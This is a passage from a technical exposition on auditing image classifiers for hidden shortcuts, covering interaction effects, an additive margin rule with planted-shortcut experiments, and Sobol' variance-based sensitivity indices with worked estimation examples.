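The example also shows why effects that add in logits can interact in decisions. The interaction is −0.2 − 1.0 − 1.0 + 2.2 = 0 for the margin, but 0 − 100 − 100 + 100 = −100 points for accuracy. They differ because the decision depends only on whether the margin is above zero. Each reversal lowers the margin by 1.2, so the first leaves it positive at 1.0 and the second changes the decision by lowering it to −0.2.

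Probabilities lie between the two, with an interaction of about −0.11. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on a statistical model of changing social networks, calls this a mechanical interaction. It can arise purely because the conversion from logits to probabilities is nonlinear, even when the logit contains no interaction term.

A mechanical interaction is still harmful, because the classifier misjudges the images in which both shortcuts point the wrong way. Thompson and Zhao (2023), in *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity*, report a consensus among epidemiologists that biological interaction should mean a departure from additive effects. In their textbook example of interaction, logistic regression found no departure from multiplicative effects. An auditor who saves the logits can test for interaction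 on both the logit and decision scales without extra work, because decisions can be computed from logits but logits cannot be recovered from decisions.

Language models can show the same pattern. *CUE-R* (2026) describes tests of a model that answers questions using retrieved passages. In 51 questions with at least two relevant passages, removing one passage lowered the answer's score by 0.205 on average, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. In seven of the 51 questions (13.7%), neither removal alone changed the answer, but removing both made it fail. *CUE-R* calls the passages in these cases complementary, although they behave more like substitutes, since either one was enough. Removing both passages lowered the score more than the worse single removal in only 19.6% of the questions.

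One-factor tests can also miss a shortcut when the experimenter retrains the model instead of editing its inputs. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) covers models that generate audio and video together. In one experiment, each of three nuisance factors was enough to determine the event the model had to predict. Randomizing one factor in training did not reduce the error outside the training distribution (0.171, against 0.160 with none randomized), and neither did randomizing two (0.201). With all three randomized, the error fell to 0.0001. An experimenter who randomized one factor at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. The result depends on the factors being perfect predictors. When each one predicted the event with a probability of 0.8, randomizing a single factor cut the error from 0.0040 to 0.0005.

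### Alavi's additive margin rule

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, turns the example of the weights into a general theory. It covers linear classifiers for two classes, in which each input has one true cue and several shortcuts, and the cues are independent of each other once the label is fixed. Each cue has a salience *s*, its weight in the decision. For an input whose true cue points to the correct class, the rule is

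margin = s_true + (sum of s over shortcuts that agree with the label) − (sum of s over reversed shortcuts),

and the classifier is right exactly when this margin is above zero. Shortcuts that the developer randomized in training have no weight and drop out of the sum. It follows that the classifier is right under every combination of reversals only if the true cue outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together.

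If the training data are noisy, meaning that each cue sometimes points to the wrong class, a cue's salience is log(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label. A shortcut that agrees 95% of the time has a salience of 2.94, and one that agrees 60% of the time has a salience of 0.41. The formula follows because independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, and logistic regression can represent such a sum exactly. If the data are noiseless, meaning that every cue always agrees with the label, the salience is the square of the cue's numerical size. In simulations with 100,000 noisy training examples, the rule disagreed with the fitted classifier in 0.39% of 7,680 cases, and all the disagreements were near ties.

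Alavi proves that a flip test can stop too early even when the data are noiseless. In the counterexample, a true cue has salience 1 and two shortcuts have salience 0.8 each, so every input starts with a margin of 2.6. Reversing one shortcut lowers the margin to 1, so no single edit changes a decision and the test ends without finding anything. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, and the classifier is wrong. If the test instead measures whether an edit moves the logit more than an irrelevant edit does, it will continue until it has found every shortcut the classifier uses.

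With noisy data, the flip test can in theory detect shortcuts that together outweigh the true cue, because some inputs already have one or more shortcuts reversed. Reversing such shortcuts one by one must take the margin past zero at some step. The input just before that step occurs with positive probability, and flipping a single shortcut on it changes the decision. However, the probability may be small. In the example with weights of 0.6, if each shortcut agrees with the label on 95% of images, flipping one shortcut changes the decision only on the 5% of images in which the other is already reversed.

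The rule also explains why removing one shortcut can make a classifier worse on some images. In one of the simulations, the true cue had a salience of 1.39 and three shortcuts had 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. When only the 1.99 shortcut is reversed, the margin is 1.39 + 2.94 + 0.41 − 1.99 = 2.75, and the classifier is right. If the developer randomizes the 2.94 shortcut in training, the margin falls to −0.19, and the classifier is wrong on the same images. If the developer also randomizes the 1.99 shortcut, the classifier is right under every combination. *Inference Dynamics* similarly warns that correcting a single cue may increase a model's relative dependence on another shortcut.

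### Planted shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs

To test the theory on deep networks, Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and added four shortcuts to the images: a small white or black patch in the corner, a slight red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and a faint grating of horizontal or vertical stripes. Each shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. Because the shortcuts were added by software, Alavi could reverse any of them without changing the animal. Alavi tested all 16 combinations of reversals on the same 2,000 test images, across five training runs.

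The networks reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test images, where the shortcuts were as reliable as in training. Under the worst combination of reversals, their accuracy was 0.0%. When the animal was replaced with one from the other class but all the shortcuts still matched the original label, the networks predicted the original label every time.

One-factor tests gave little sign of this. Reversing a single shortcut mostly left accuracy at 93% or more, because the other three still agreed with the label. Reversing two shortcuts at once exposed the dependence. In four of the five runs, every pair brought accuracy below the level on ordinary test images. The exception was a run in which the network hardly used the grating. Some pairs should be far more revealing than others. Reversing a shortcut moved the margin by about 7.5 for the patch, 7.4 for the border, and 3.6 each for the tint and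 the grating. If these effects add and the animal has no effect, reversing both the patch and the border makes the average margin clearly negative, while reversing both the tint and the grating leaves it positive.

Single reversals were informative if the auditor kept the margin of each image. Write m(x) for the margin of image *x* with no shortcut reversed, and D_j(x) for the amount by which reversing shortcut *j* alone lowers it. The prediction for a set *F* of reversals is

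m(x) − (sum of D_j(x) over the shortcuts in F),

and the predicted accuracy is the share of images for which this is above zero. Across 880 combinations of network and reversals, the predictions explained 99.6% of the variance in accuracy and were off by 1.0 percentage point on average and 16 at most. Some of these cases were easy, because they included networks that Alavi had trained to ignore one or more of the shortcuts. But using each shortcut's average effect instead of its effect on each image raised the largest error to 69.8 points, so the image-by-image record mattered.

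In another experiment with eight shortcuts, Alavi compared two versions of a procedure that searches for shortcuts, retrains the network with those shortcuts randomized, and searches again. Randomizing any single shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the original networks' decisions. The version based on changed decisions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, one in another run, and all eight in the remaining run. The version based on changes in the margin found all eight in every run, and accuracy under the worst combination of reversals rose from 0% to 71.2%.

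The flip test did better in other experiments. With four shortcuts, it missed the tint at first in three of the five runs but found it after another round of retraining. On composites made from real photographs, it found the same shortcuts as the margin test in every run. The case against flip tests is therefore strongest when many shortcuts support one another.

Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land or water scenes and added a watermark to some of the images. The background agreed with the type of bird in 95% of the training images, and the watermark agreed with it in 90%. These composites showed how much reversing both cues together can add to the effect of reversing either one alone.

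| Cues reversed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6% |
| Background | 91.9% |
| Watermark | 97.3% |
| Both | 66.5% |

If the separate losses of 7.7 and 2.3 points simply added up, accuracy would be 89.6% when both cues point the wrong way, but the measured accuracy is 23.1 points lower. With a threshold of 90%, the classifier passes both one-factor tests but fails badly when both cues change. In the UrbanCars benchmark, both the background and a second object predict the type of car. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points when only the background conflicted with the label, by 10.1 when only the object did, and by 61.4 when both did.

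### Limits of the margin test and the linear theory

A test based on logits raises more false alarms than one based on decisions, because almost any edit moves a logit slightly. It therefore needs a comparison with edits that should not matter, and these are easy to choose badly. In some tests on the composites, Alavi first used small changes in brightness and blur for comparison. By that standard, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one water scene with another, counted as evidence of a shortcut. After seeing these results, Alavi instead compared each edit with placebo edits of the same kind. The false alarms disappeared, and all the real shortcuts found in the first round remained.

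The size of a logit change is also hard to compare between networks. In early runs of the cat and dog experiment, the logit scale varied about fivefold between networks that differed only in their random seed. A small change is evidence only about the network tested. In the run where the grating hardly mattered, randomizing it moved the margin by 0.08. After retraining with the other three shortcuts randomized, randomizing the grating moved the margin by 2.97.

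The linear theory predicted the direction of most changes in the deep networks but predicted their size less reliably. When Alavi randomized an additional shortcut in training, 97.6% of the significant changes in accuracy had the predicted sign. The theory also predicts no change for images on which every reversed shortcut is already randomized, but accuracy on these fell by 8.5 points on average. The theory assumes that the true cue points to the correct class, but the networks found some of the animals hard to tell apart, and the remaining shortcuts had been helping them classify those images.

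On the bird composites, the average effects would have been falsely reassuring. Alavi puts the weight of the bird at about 4.7 and the combined weight of the two shortcuts at about 3.5, so the rule predicts no errors even with both shortcuts reversed. But accuracy fell to 66.5%, because the weights vary between images and the average is a poor guide to images with small margins.

The theory also predicts a sharp limit on bad edits in training, which change the true class but keep the old label. The classifier should classify correctly under every combination of reversals until bad edits exceed that limit, and then fail under some combinations. In the cat and dog networks, accuracy under the worst combination instead declined gradually, from 73.3% with no bad edits to 54.7% when 30% of the edits were bad.

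The effects on the margin added up well in the cat and dog networks, but they may not for other nuisance factors. For example, a rotated weld may be hard to recognise only when it is also dark. The interaction is then in the logit itself, so the auditor cannot predict the joint effect from single changes, even by recording each image's margin.

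## Dividing the variance of a model's output among factors

When the effects of several factors are not additive, an auditor needs a measure that covers joint changes as well as single ones. Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all the factors at once and divides the variance of the score, its average squared distance from the mean, among the factors and their combinations. Each factor gets two indices between 0 and 1. The first-order index counts only the factor's main effect, while the total index also counts every interaction that includes the factor.

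### Splitting the score into separate effects

Write Y for the score and X₁, …, X_k for the factors. Each factor has a range and a probability distribution over that range. The factors must also be independent, which the auditor can ensure by drawing each value separately. (In archive photographs the factors are often correlated, and the division below then breaks down.) Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, writes the score as a constant, plus one term for each factor, one for each pair, and so on up to a term for all *k* factors together:

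Y = f₀ + Σ f_i(X_i) + Σ f_ij(X_i, X_j) + … + f_12…k(X₁, …, X_k).

The terms are built up from averages:

f₀ = E[Y]

f_i(X_i) = E[Y | X_i] − f₀

f_ij(X_i, X_j) = E[Y | X_i, X_j] − f_i(X_i) − f_j(X_j) − f₀.

E[Y | X_i], the average score at a given value of X_i, is the curve from an averaged sweep. So f_i is the main effect of factor *i*, measured from the overall mean, and f_ij is the interaction of factors *i* and *j*. The last term is defined as whatever remains, so the sum is exact for any function.

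The variances of these terms add up because each term averages to zero over any one of its own factors. For example, averaging f₁₂ over X₂ gives E[Y | X₁] − f₁ − 0 − f₀, which is zero by the definition of f₁. Now take any two different terms. At least one factor appears in one of them and not in the other, and averaging their product over that factor gives zero. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and

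Var(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_12…k,

where each V is the variance of one term.

The classifier from the earlier 2×2 table that fails on rotated, dim images makes a small example. If the four factor settings are equally likely, the variance of its accuracies (96, 92, 90 and 60%) splits as follows:

| Term | Value in each cell | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±9.5 | 90.25 | 0.44 |
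| Brightness | ±8.5 | 72.25 | 0.35 |
| Interaction | ±6.5 | 42.25 | 0.21 |
| Total | | 204.75 | 1.00 |

### The first-order index and the total index

The first-order index of a factor is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y).

To compute S for a factor, the auditor runs an averaged sweep of that factor, takes the variance of the resulting curve, and divides it by the variance of the score. In the example, S is 0.44 for rotation and 0.35 for brightness.

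The index also has a second meaning. The variance of any score splits into two parts,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X_i]) + E[Var(Y | X_i)],

and the second part is the variance that remains, on average, once X_i is fixed. S_i is therefore the share of the variance that an engineer can expect to remove by fixing factor *i*. Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, recommend this index for deciding which factor to pin down first, but they call the choice a gamble, because the result depends on where the factor ends up. If a bracket holds the camera upright, accuracy in the example varies only between 96 and 92%, and the variance falls from 204.75 to 4. If the bracket holds it in the rotated position, accuracy varies between 90 and 60%, and the variance rises to 225. The average of 4 and 225 is 114.5, which is 90.25 less than the original variance, as the table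 predicts.

The total index is

T_i = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y),

where X_~i stands for all the factors except *i*. To compute it, the auditor fixes all the other factors at some setting, varies factor *i* alone, and takes the variance of the score. The auditor then averages this variance over the possible settings of the others and divides by Var(Y). Each of these steps is a baseline sweep from a different starting point, so the total index averages what baseline sweeps would find from everywhere in the tested range. In the example, rotation changes accuracy from 96 to 90% in normal light, a variance of 9, and from 92 to 60% in dim light, a variance of 256. The average is 132.5, so T is 132.5/204.75, or 0.65.

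The same number comes from adding up shares. Fixing every factor except *i* removes all the terms that do not contain *i*, and what remains is the main effect of *i* and all its interactions. With three factors, for instance,

T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃,

where S₁₂ is the share of the variance due to the interaction of factors 1 and 2, and so on. In the 2×2 example, T for rotation is 0.44 + 0.21 = 0.65, and T for brightness is 0.35 + 0.21 = 0.56. The difference T_i − S_i is the share due to interactions that include factor *i*.

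The first-order indices add up to at most 1 and the total indices to at least 1, with equality only for an additive score. Cho and Joseph (2026) explain in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that the first-order indices leave out every interaction, while the total indices count an interaction once for each factor in it. In the example, the two sums are 0.79 and 1.21.

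An auditor could instead report the share of every term, but a decomposition with *k* factors has 2^k − 1 terms besides the constant. For ten factors, that is 1,023 terms, 45 of them for pairs (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021, *sensobol*). Reporting only the two indices for each factor reduces this to 20 numbers. Auditors estimate the indices from a sample of factor settings.

### Why a total index of zero rules out dependence

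A variance is never negative, so the average in the definition of T_i is zero only if Var(Y | X_~i) is zero at almost every setting of the other factors. At those settings, changing factor *i* does not change the score. Conversely, if the score never depends on factor *i*, all these variances are zero and so is T_i. Saltelli and colleagues therefore call T_i = 0 a necessary and sufficient condition for a factor to have no influence.

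The word "almost" allows for exceptions with a total probability of zero. If rotation varies continuously, a classifier that fails only at exactly 45 degrees has T = 0 for rotation, because a random angle has zero probability of being exactly 45 degrees. If the audit uses finitely many levels, each with nonzero probability, there are no exceptions among them.

A first-order index of zero is much weaker evidence than a total index of zero that the output does not depend on a factor. It shows only that the output stays flat as the factor varies, once averaged over the other factors. This also happens when rises at some settings of the other factors cancel falls at others. The total index squares the changes before averaging them, so a rise cannot offset a fall.

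An auditor may also want to drop a factor whose total index T_i is small but not zero. Suppose the auditor fixes the factor at a value drawn at random from its range and uses the resulting scores in place of the true ones. Sobol′ proves that the mean squared error, as a share of Var(Y), is at least T_i and has at least a 50% chance of being below 3T_i. With a total index of 0.01, the error is at least 1% of the variance and has at least a 50% chance of being below 3%.

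### The indices of the three hidden shortcuts

Each of the three ways a shortcut can pass a one-factor test produces a different pattern in the two indices. In the table, each cue or condition is present half the time unless another probability is given.

| Case | Score | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness helps one class and harms the other | Correctness | 0 | 1 |
| Failure needs rotation and dim light | Correctness | 0.33 | 0.67 |
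| The same, each with probability 0.1 | Correctness | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Two shortcuts back each other up | Margin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same | Correctness | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The first row describes the classifier that calls every bright image A and every dark image B. The factors are brightness and class, and correctness is 1 in two of the four cells and 0 in the other two, so its variance is 1/4. Average correctness is 1/2 at both brightness levels, so S = 0 for brightness. With the class fixed, correctness still changes between 0 and 1 with brightness, and its variance is still 1/4, so T = 1. Class has the same two indices. All of the variance comes from the interaction between the two factors, as it does in an exercise by Saltelli and colleagues in which the output is the product of two inputs that each average zero.

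The next two rows concern good welds that the classifier misjudges only when they are both rotated and dark. Let each condition have probability *p*, independently of the other. The classifier fails with probability p², so Var(Y) = p²(1 − p²). Among rotated images a share *p* fail, and among upright ones none do, so the averaged curve for rotation has variance p³(1 − p). For the total index, rotation matters only on dark images, which make up a share *p* of the total, and there the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing by Var(Y) gives

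S = p / (1 + p) and T = 1 / (1 + p).

As the combination becomes rarer, the first-order index shrinks and the total index grows. If a failure needs *t* factors instead of two, then

T = (1 − p) / (1 − p^t) and S = p^(t − 1) · T.

For the failure that lowered each averaged curve by only 0.8 percentage points, with four factors at five equally likely levels, S is 0.006 and T is 0.80. If half of the test images show defective welds, which this classifier always gets right, the class becomes one more factor that must take a particular value for the classifier to fail. With two conditions of probability 1/2 each, adding the class lowers S for rotation from 1/3 to 1/7 and T from 2/3 to 4/7.

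In the last two rows, the margin is 1 for the true cue, plus or minus 0.6 for each of the two shortcuts. Each shortcut therefore contributes a variance of 0.36, half of the total of 0.72. S and T are equal because the effects add up exactly. The decision is wrong only when both shortcuts point to the wrong class, so correctness has the same structure here as for the rotated, dark welds, and a third of its variance is due to interaction. If each shortcut agrees with the label on 95% of images, S for correctness falls to about 0.05 and T rises to about 0.95, while both stay at 0.5 for the margin.

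Even for an additive margin, a factor's share of the variance depends on the square of its effect, so the shares are not proportional to the effects. In Alavi's cat and dog networks, reversing the corner patch moved the margin by about 7.5, and reversing the tint moved it by about 3.6, roughly half as much. If the effects of the four shortcuts add and each is reversed half the time, the patch accounts for 0.41 of the variance they cause, more than four times the tint's 0.09.

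### The Ishigami function

In the examples so far, the failure was known in advance. Researchers often test sensitivity methods on the Ishigami function, whose third input also has a first-order index of zero for a less obvious reason. The function is

Y = sin X₁ + 7 sin² X₂ + 0.1 X₃⁴ sin X₁,

with each input uniform between −π and π. Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, list its exact indices:

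| Input | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.314 | 0.558 |
| X₂ | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.244 |

X₃ controls how strongly Y depends on X₁. When X₃ is 0, the part of Y that depends on X₁ varies between −1 and 1, and when X₃ is π, it varies between about −10.7 and 10.7. Because sin X₁ averages to zero, the average of Y is 3.5 at every value of X₃. A baseline sweep of X₃ from the centre of the range is also flat, because sin 0 = 0 removes the last term. If the sweep starts from X₁ = π/2 instead, Y rises by 9.7 as X₃ goes from 0 to π.

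The formulas in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) give a total variance of 13.8, of which X₁ alone contributes 4.3 and X₂ alone 6.1. The remaining 3.4 comes from the interaction of X₁ and X₃, which is included in the total indices of both, so T exceeds S by 0.244 for each. T and S are equal for X₂, so it takes part in no interaction.

### The image and its class as factors

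An image audit usually applies each factor setting to many images. Averaging the score over the test set before dividing its variance removes every interaction between a nuisance factor and the image, including the one that matters when effects on different images cancel. For the classifier that decides by brightness alone, the average accuracy is 50% at both brightness levels, so Var(Y) is zero and the indices are undefined.

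The auditor can fix this by treating the image as one more factor, drawn at random from the test set. The decomposition allows this because its inputs may be images, sounds or video, according to *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016). The image is independent of the nuisance factors as long as the auditor uses the same distribution of settings for every image. Each image already has a class, so the auditor does not need to draw the class separately. To see how much of an interaction with the image is due to class, the auditor can average the interaction term within each class and compare the variance of these averages with the variance of the whole term.

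Consider again the milder classifier, with three equally likely light levels. Its accuracy is 82, 90 and 98% on class A as the light gets brighter, and 98, 90 and 82% on class B. Suppose that brightening an image of A never turns a right answer wrong, and that dimming an image of B never does so either. The result depends on what counts as the score:

| Score | S for brightness | T for brightness |
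|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on all images | Undefined | Undefined |
| Average accuracy on each class | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness on each image | 0 | 0.40 |

In the last row, differences between images that are unrelated to brightness also contribute to the variance. The classifier gets 82% of the images right at every light level and 2% wrong at every level. Its answers on the other 16% depend on the light, and these images account for the total index of 0.40 for light. The remaining 0.60 is the main effect of the image, which arises because some welds are harder to classify than others.

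Only 0.05 of the 0.40 comes from the difference between the class averages. The other 0.35 comes from differences among images of the same class, since the model's output changes at the first step in brightness for some, at the second for others, and not at all for most. An auditor who used class as a factor but ignored the individual images would miss this part. This part could be large even if the accuracy on each class never changed, for instance if dimming turned as many predictions within a class from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

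Whether a score is additive also depends on what the auditor varies. Saltelli and colleagues show this with a sum of four quantities, each multiplied by a weight. The sum is additive when the weights are fixed, but not when they vary too. Although every weight then has S = 0, because the quantities average zero, the fourth weight has a total index of 0.578. Similarly, an auditor may find that rotation and brightness have additive effects on the logit for a single weld image, but find large interactions across a thousand images because the effect of brightness depends on the weld.

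Sobol′ also defines both indices for groups of factors. The total index of all the nuisance factors together is 1 minus the first-order index of the image, and it is zero only if the score depends on none of them. In the example it is again 0.40, since brightness is the only nuisance factor. With more nuisance factors, the auditor cannot get this figure by adding up their separate total indices, because an interaction between nuisance factors is included in the total index of each factor involved. For the welds misjudged when both rotated and dark, where each condition has probability 0.1, the two total indices add up to 1.82, but the group's total index is 1.

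### What the indices leave out

Squaring removes the sign of an effect, so a factor that raises the logit by 3 has the same indices as one that lowers it by 3. The auditor should therefore also plot the averaged curve or, if S is close to zero and T is not, separate curves for each class or image.

A factor's total index also does not identify which other factors it interacts with. Suppose four factors each take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. The scores X₁X₂ + X₃X₄ and X₁X₃ + X₂X₄ have no interacting pair in common, but in both cases every factor has S = 0 and T = 1/2. In the Ishigami function, the total indices identify the interacting pair only because X₂ has no interactions, which leaves X₁ and X₃. In general, the auditor has to compute each pair's share of the variance. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* does this for a ten-input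 model of how metals deform. The sixth input explains about 70% of the variance on its own, its interaction with the third explains 6%, and its interaction with the seventh explains 3%. The sixth input's total index alone would not have separated the two interactions.

The indices also do not show whether a dependence is harmful. The additive classifier from the first 2×2 table, with accuracies of 96, 92, 90 and 86%, has a variance of 13, and rotation's total index is 9/13, or 0.69. For the classifier whose accuracy falls to 60%, the index is 0.65. Rotation has a slightly higher index for the classifier it affects much less, because the index is a share of a much smaller variance. The auditor should therefore report Var(Y), or the lowest accuracy found, next to the indices.

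A factor can have a small total index even if it causes severe failures, as long as they are rare. Suppose a classifier always gets the same 20% of images wrong, and gets every image wrong when the lamp flickers, which happens once in 1,000 photographs. The total index for flicker is about 0.005, because nearly all of the variance in correctness comes from the difference between that 20% and the other images. Puy and colleagues note that variance may be a poor summary when the output is highly skewed. A score that is almost always 1 and occasionally 0 is skewed in this way.

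### How the ranges determine the shares

All the shares depend on the ranges that the auditor chooses, including the shares of factors whose own range stays the same. Suppose a logit falls by 0.1 for each degree of clockwise rotation and rises by 2 for each unit of brightness, with no interaction. Rotation is uniform between −10 and 10 degrees and brightness between 0.5 and 1.5. A uniform variable whose range has width *w* has variance w²/12, so the contributions are

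rotation: 0.1² × 20²/12 = 1/3

brightness: 2² × 1²/12 = 1/3.

Each factor has S = T = 0.5. If the auditor widens the rotation range to −30 to 30 degrees, the contribution of rotation rises ninefold to 3, and the indices become 0.9 for rotation and 0.1 for brightness, even though the classifier responds to brightness exactly as before. An auditor who drops every factor with an index below 0.2 would keep brightness in the first audit and drop it in the second.

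Interactions make such changes harder to predict. Saltelli and colleagues analyse a simple model of an epidemic in a village, in which the chance of infection per contact is multiplied by the rate of contact. They estimate first-order indices of 0.49 for the chance of infection and 0.41 for the rate of contact. They then assume that people avoid one another, which lowers the typical rate of contact and roughly halves its standard deviation. Although the rate of contact now varies less, its index rises to 0.76. The index for the chance of infection drops to 0.14, though its distribution is unchanged, because that chance makes less difference when people have few contacts.

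A sweep can also miss a dependence if the range is too narrow. *AVaN Pack* (2019) uses the Ishigami function with each input between −π/10 and π/10, a tenth of the usual range. On this range X₃⁴ never exceeds 0.01, so X₃ can hardly affect the output. Its total index is less than one part in ten million, compared with 0.244 on the full range. X₁ and X₂ have indices of about 0.45 and 0.55. An auditor who tested only these ranges would conclude that the score is additive and that X₃ does not matter.

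## Estimating the indices and what it costs

The indices in the examples so far came from known formulas or complete tables of scores. An auditor of a real classifier has neither. Six factors with ten levels each have a million combinations, so the auditor has to estimate the indices from a sample.

### Swapping one column at a time

The standard method starts with two tables, A and B, each with N rows and *k* columns. Each column represents a factor, and each row gives one setting of all the factors. The auditor fills both tables by drawing values from the distributions chosen for the audit. For each factor *i*, the auditor then copies A and replaces column *i* with column *i* of B to make a new table, A_i. The classifier runs on every row of all *k* + 2 tables.

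Write a, b and c_i for the scores on the same row of A, B and A_i, and V for the estimated variance of the score. Jansen's formulas, in the version that Puy and colleagues give for their *sensobol* software, are

T_i ≈ Σ (a − c_i)² / (2N · V)

S_i ≈ 1 − Σ (b − c_i)² / (2N · V),

where each sum runs over the N rows. Both rely on the fact that half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance. On any row, A and A_i differ only in factor *i*, so half their average squared difference estimates the variance that factor *i* causes while the others stay fixed. This is the numerator of the total index. B and A_i have only factor *i* in common, so their differences estimate the variance that remains once factor *i* is fixed. Subtracting that share from 1 leaves the first-order index. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent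 pathogens* (2026) uses this pair of formulas because they are numerically more stable and vary less than the alternatives, particularly for strongly nonlinear models.

The classifier from the 2×2 table, with accuracies of 96, 92, 90 and 60%, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose N is 4 and the draws come out as follows:

| Row | A | B | A with B's rotation | A with B's light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
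| 1 | Upright, normal: 96 | Rotated, normal: 90 | Rotated, normal: 90 | Upright, normal: 96 |
| 2 | Upright, dim: 92 | Rotated, dim: 60 | Rotated, dim: 60 | Upright, dim: 92 |
| 3 | Rotated, normal: 90 | Upright, dim: 92 | Upright, normal: 96 | Rotated, dim: 60 |
| 4 | Rotated, dim: 60 | Rotated, normal: 90 | Rotated, dim: 60 | Rotated, normal: 90 |

The scores in A have a variance of 204.75. For rotation, the differences between A and the swapped table are 6, 32, −6 and 0. Their squares sum to 1,096, and dividing by 2N = 8 gives 137, so T ≈ 137/204.75 = 0.67. The differences between B and the swapped table are 0, 0, −4 and 30. The same calculation gives 916/8 = 114.5, so S ≈ 1 − 114.5/204.75 = 0.44. The exact values are T = 0.65 and S = 0.44.

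The same four rows give impossible values for both brightness indices. The sums of squares are 1,800 for the total index and 2,084 for the first-order index, so T ≈ 1.10 and S ≈ −0.27, compared with exact values of 0.56 and 0.35. Brightness changed in only two rows of A, and both happened to have rotated images, for which brightness matters most.

### What the runs buy

The method tests N(k + 2) factor settings, or 8,192 with six factors and N = 1,024. The auditor can generate the values with ordinary random numbers or with quasi-random numbers, which spread the settings more evenly. Puy and colleagues consider quasi-random numbers the safest choice for a function of unknown behaviour, although ordinary random numbers may do better when high-order interactions are important.

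Each setting needs only one image. The auditor draws an image for each row of A and keeps it with that row in all six swapped tables, so that any difference between a and c_i comes from changing factor *i*, not the weld. Each row of B gets its own image. The resulting estimates are the same as if the image were treated as another factor. If B reused A's images, b and c_i would share both the image and factor *i*, and the formula for S_i would wrongly include the main effect of the image and its interaction with factor *i*. For the classifier tested at three light levels, this mistake would raise S for brightness from 0 to 1. Estimating the two indices of the image itself takes one more swapped table, which adds 1,024 runs.

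A baseline sweep of six factors at ten levels on 1,000 images takes 60,000 runs, or 55,000 if the factors share one test of the baseline setting. That is about seven times as many as the swaps need, but the sweep measures something else. If accuracy is near 90%, each point on a curve has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2 points.

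For the swaps, suppose the score is correctness and accuracy averages 90% over all settings, so V is 0.09. Changing a factor with T = 0.2 then changes whether the output is correct in 2 × 0.09 × 0.2 = 3.6% of the pairs, or about 37 of the 1,024. Ignoring the error in V, the standard error of T is about 0.03, and the 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.26. The auditor learns that the factor matters, including through interactions, but not which of its levels lowers accuracy. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs.

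With only 8,192 runs, the sweep could use 136 images at each level, and the intervals would widen to about ±5 points, which is still narrow enough to detect a 14-point drop at −30 degrees. However, a one-factor sweep could not reveal an interaction even with millions of images.

### Sampling error

Auditors usually measure the error of these estimates by bootstrapping. They draw N rows at random, with replacement, from the N already tested, keep all of each row's scores together, and recompute the indices. *Dominant ionic currents in rabbit ventricular action potential dynamics* (2025) repeats this 1,000 times to get 95% intervals, instead of repeating the whole estimation, which takes more computation. The bootstrap needs no new model runs, and SciPy, a standard scientific Python library, provides it for both indices.

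Puy and colleagues show the intervals for a test function with eight inputs and N = 1,024. The third input has an estimated first-order index S of 0.025, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.054. The first input has an S of 0.72 (interval 0.58 to 0.85) and a T of 0.80 (0.73 to 0.87), so its two intervals overlap. The function does contain an interaction with the first input, but these two intervals alone would not be enough to establish it. To check for an interaction, an auditor can instead compute T − S in every resample and put an interval around the difference.

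Negative estimates come from subtracting two numbers that are nearly equal. Setting them to zero hides how large the error is. The errors also add up over many factors. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, the estimated first-order indices for a model with 1,000 inputs, nearly all of them unimportant, sum to far more than 1, the theoretical limit.

Rankings are unstable for the same reason. Suppose two factors have total indices of 0.20 and 0.24 in the audit with 1,024 rows. If their errors are independent, the estimates will be in the wrong order about one time in five.

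The choice of formula also affects the accuracy of the estimates. Azzini, Mara and Rosati (2020), in *Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices*, examined a popular first-order formula that multiplies scores instead of squaring their differences. On the Ishigami function with 128 rows, its estimate for X₂ sometimes exceeded the total index, although X₂'s first-order and total indices are equal. When they added 100 to every score, which leaves the variance unchanged, the first-order estimates became much worse for the inputs that interact. Jansen's formulas use only differences between scores, so an added constant cancels. An auditor who uses a product formula should first subtract the average score from every score.

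Azzini and colleagues propose two formulas that also use the reverse swap, in which B takes a column from A. They require 2N(k + 1) settings, or 14,336 for six factors and N = 1,024. Each row then gives a 2×2 table in which factor *i* comes from A or B, and the other factors together come from A or B. The gap between the two estimates is proportional to the sum of the squared interaction contrasts in these tables, so it is never negative, and it is exactly zero if factor *i* does not interact with the others, even with only ten rows.

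Another check is to add a dummy factor, an extra column that the transformation software ignores. Its true indices are zero, so its first-order estimate shows how far sampling error alone can move an estimate from zero. Jansen's formula should give the dummy a total index of exactly zero, because swapping its column changes nothing and a − c_i = 0 on every row. Any other value means something else changed, such as the image or the random noise the software adds to it. The auditor can prevent this by keeping the same random seed with each row through the swaps.

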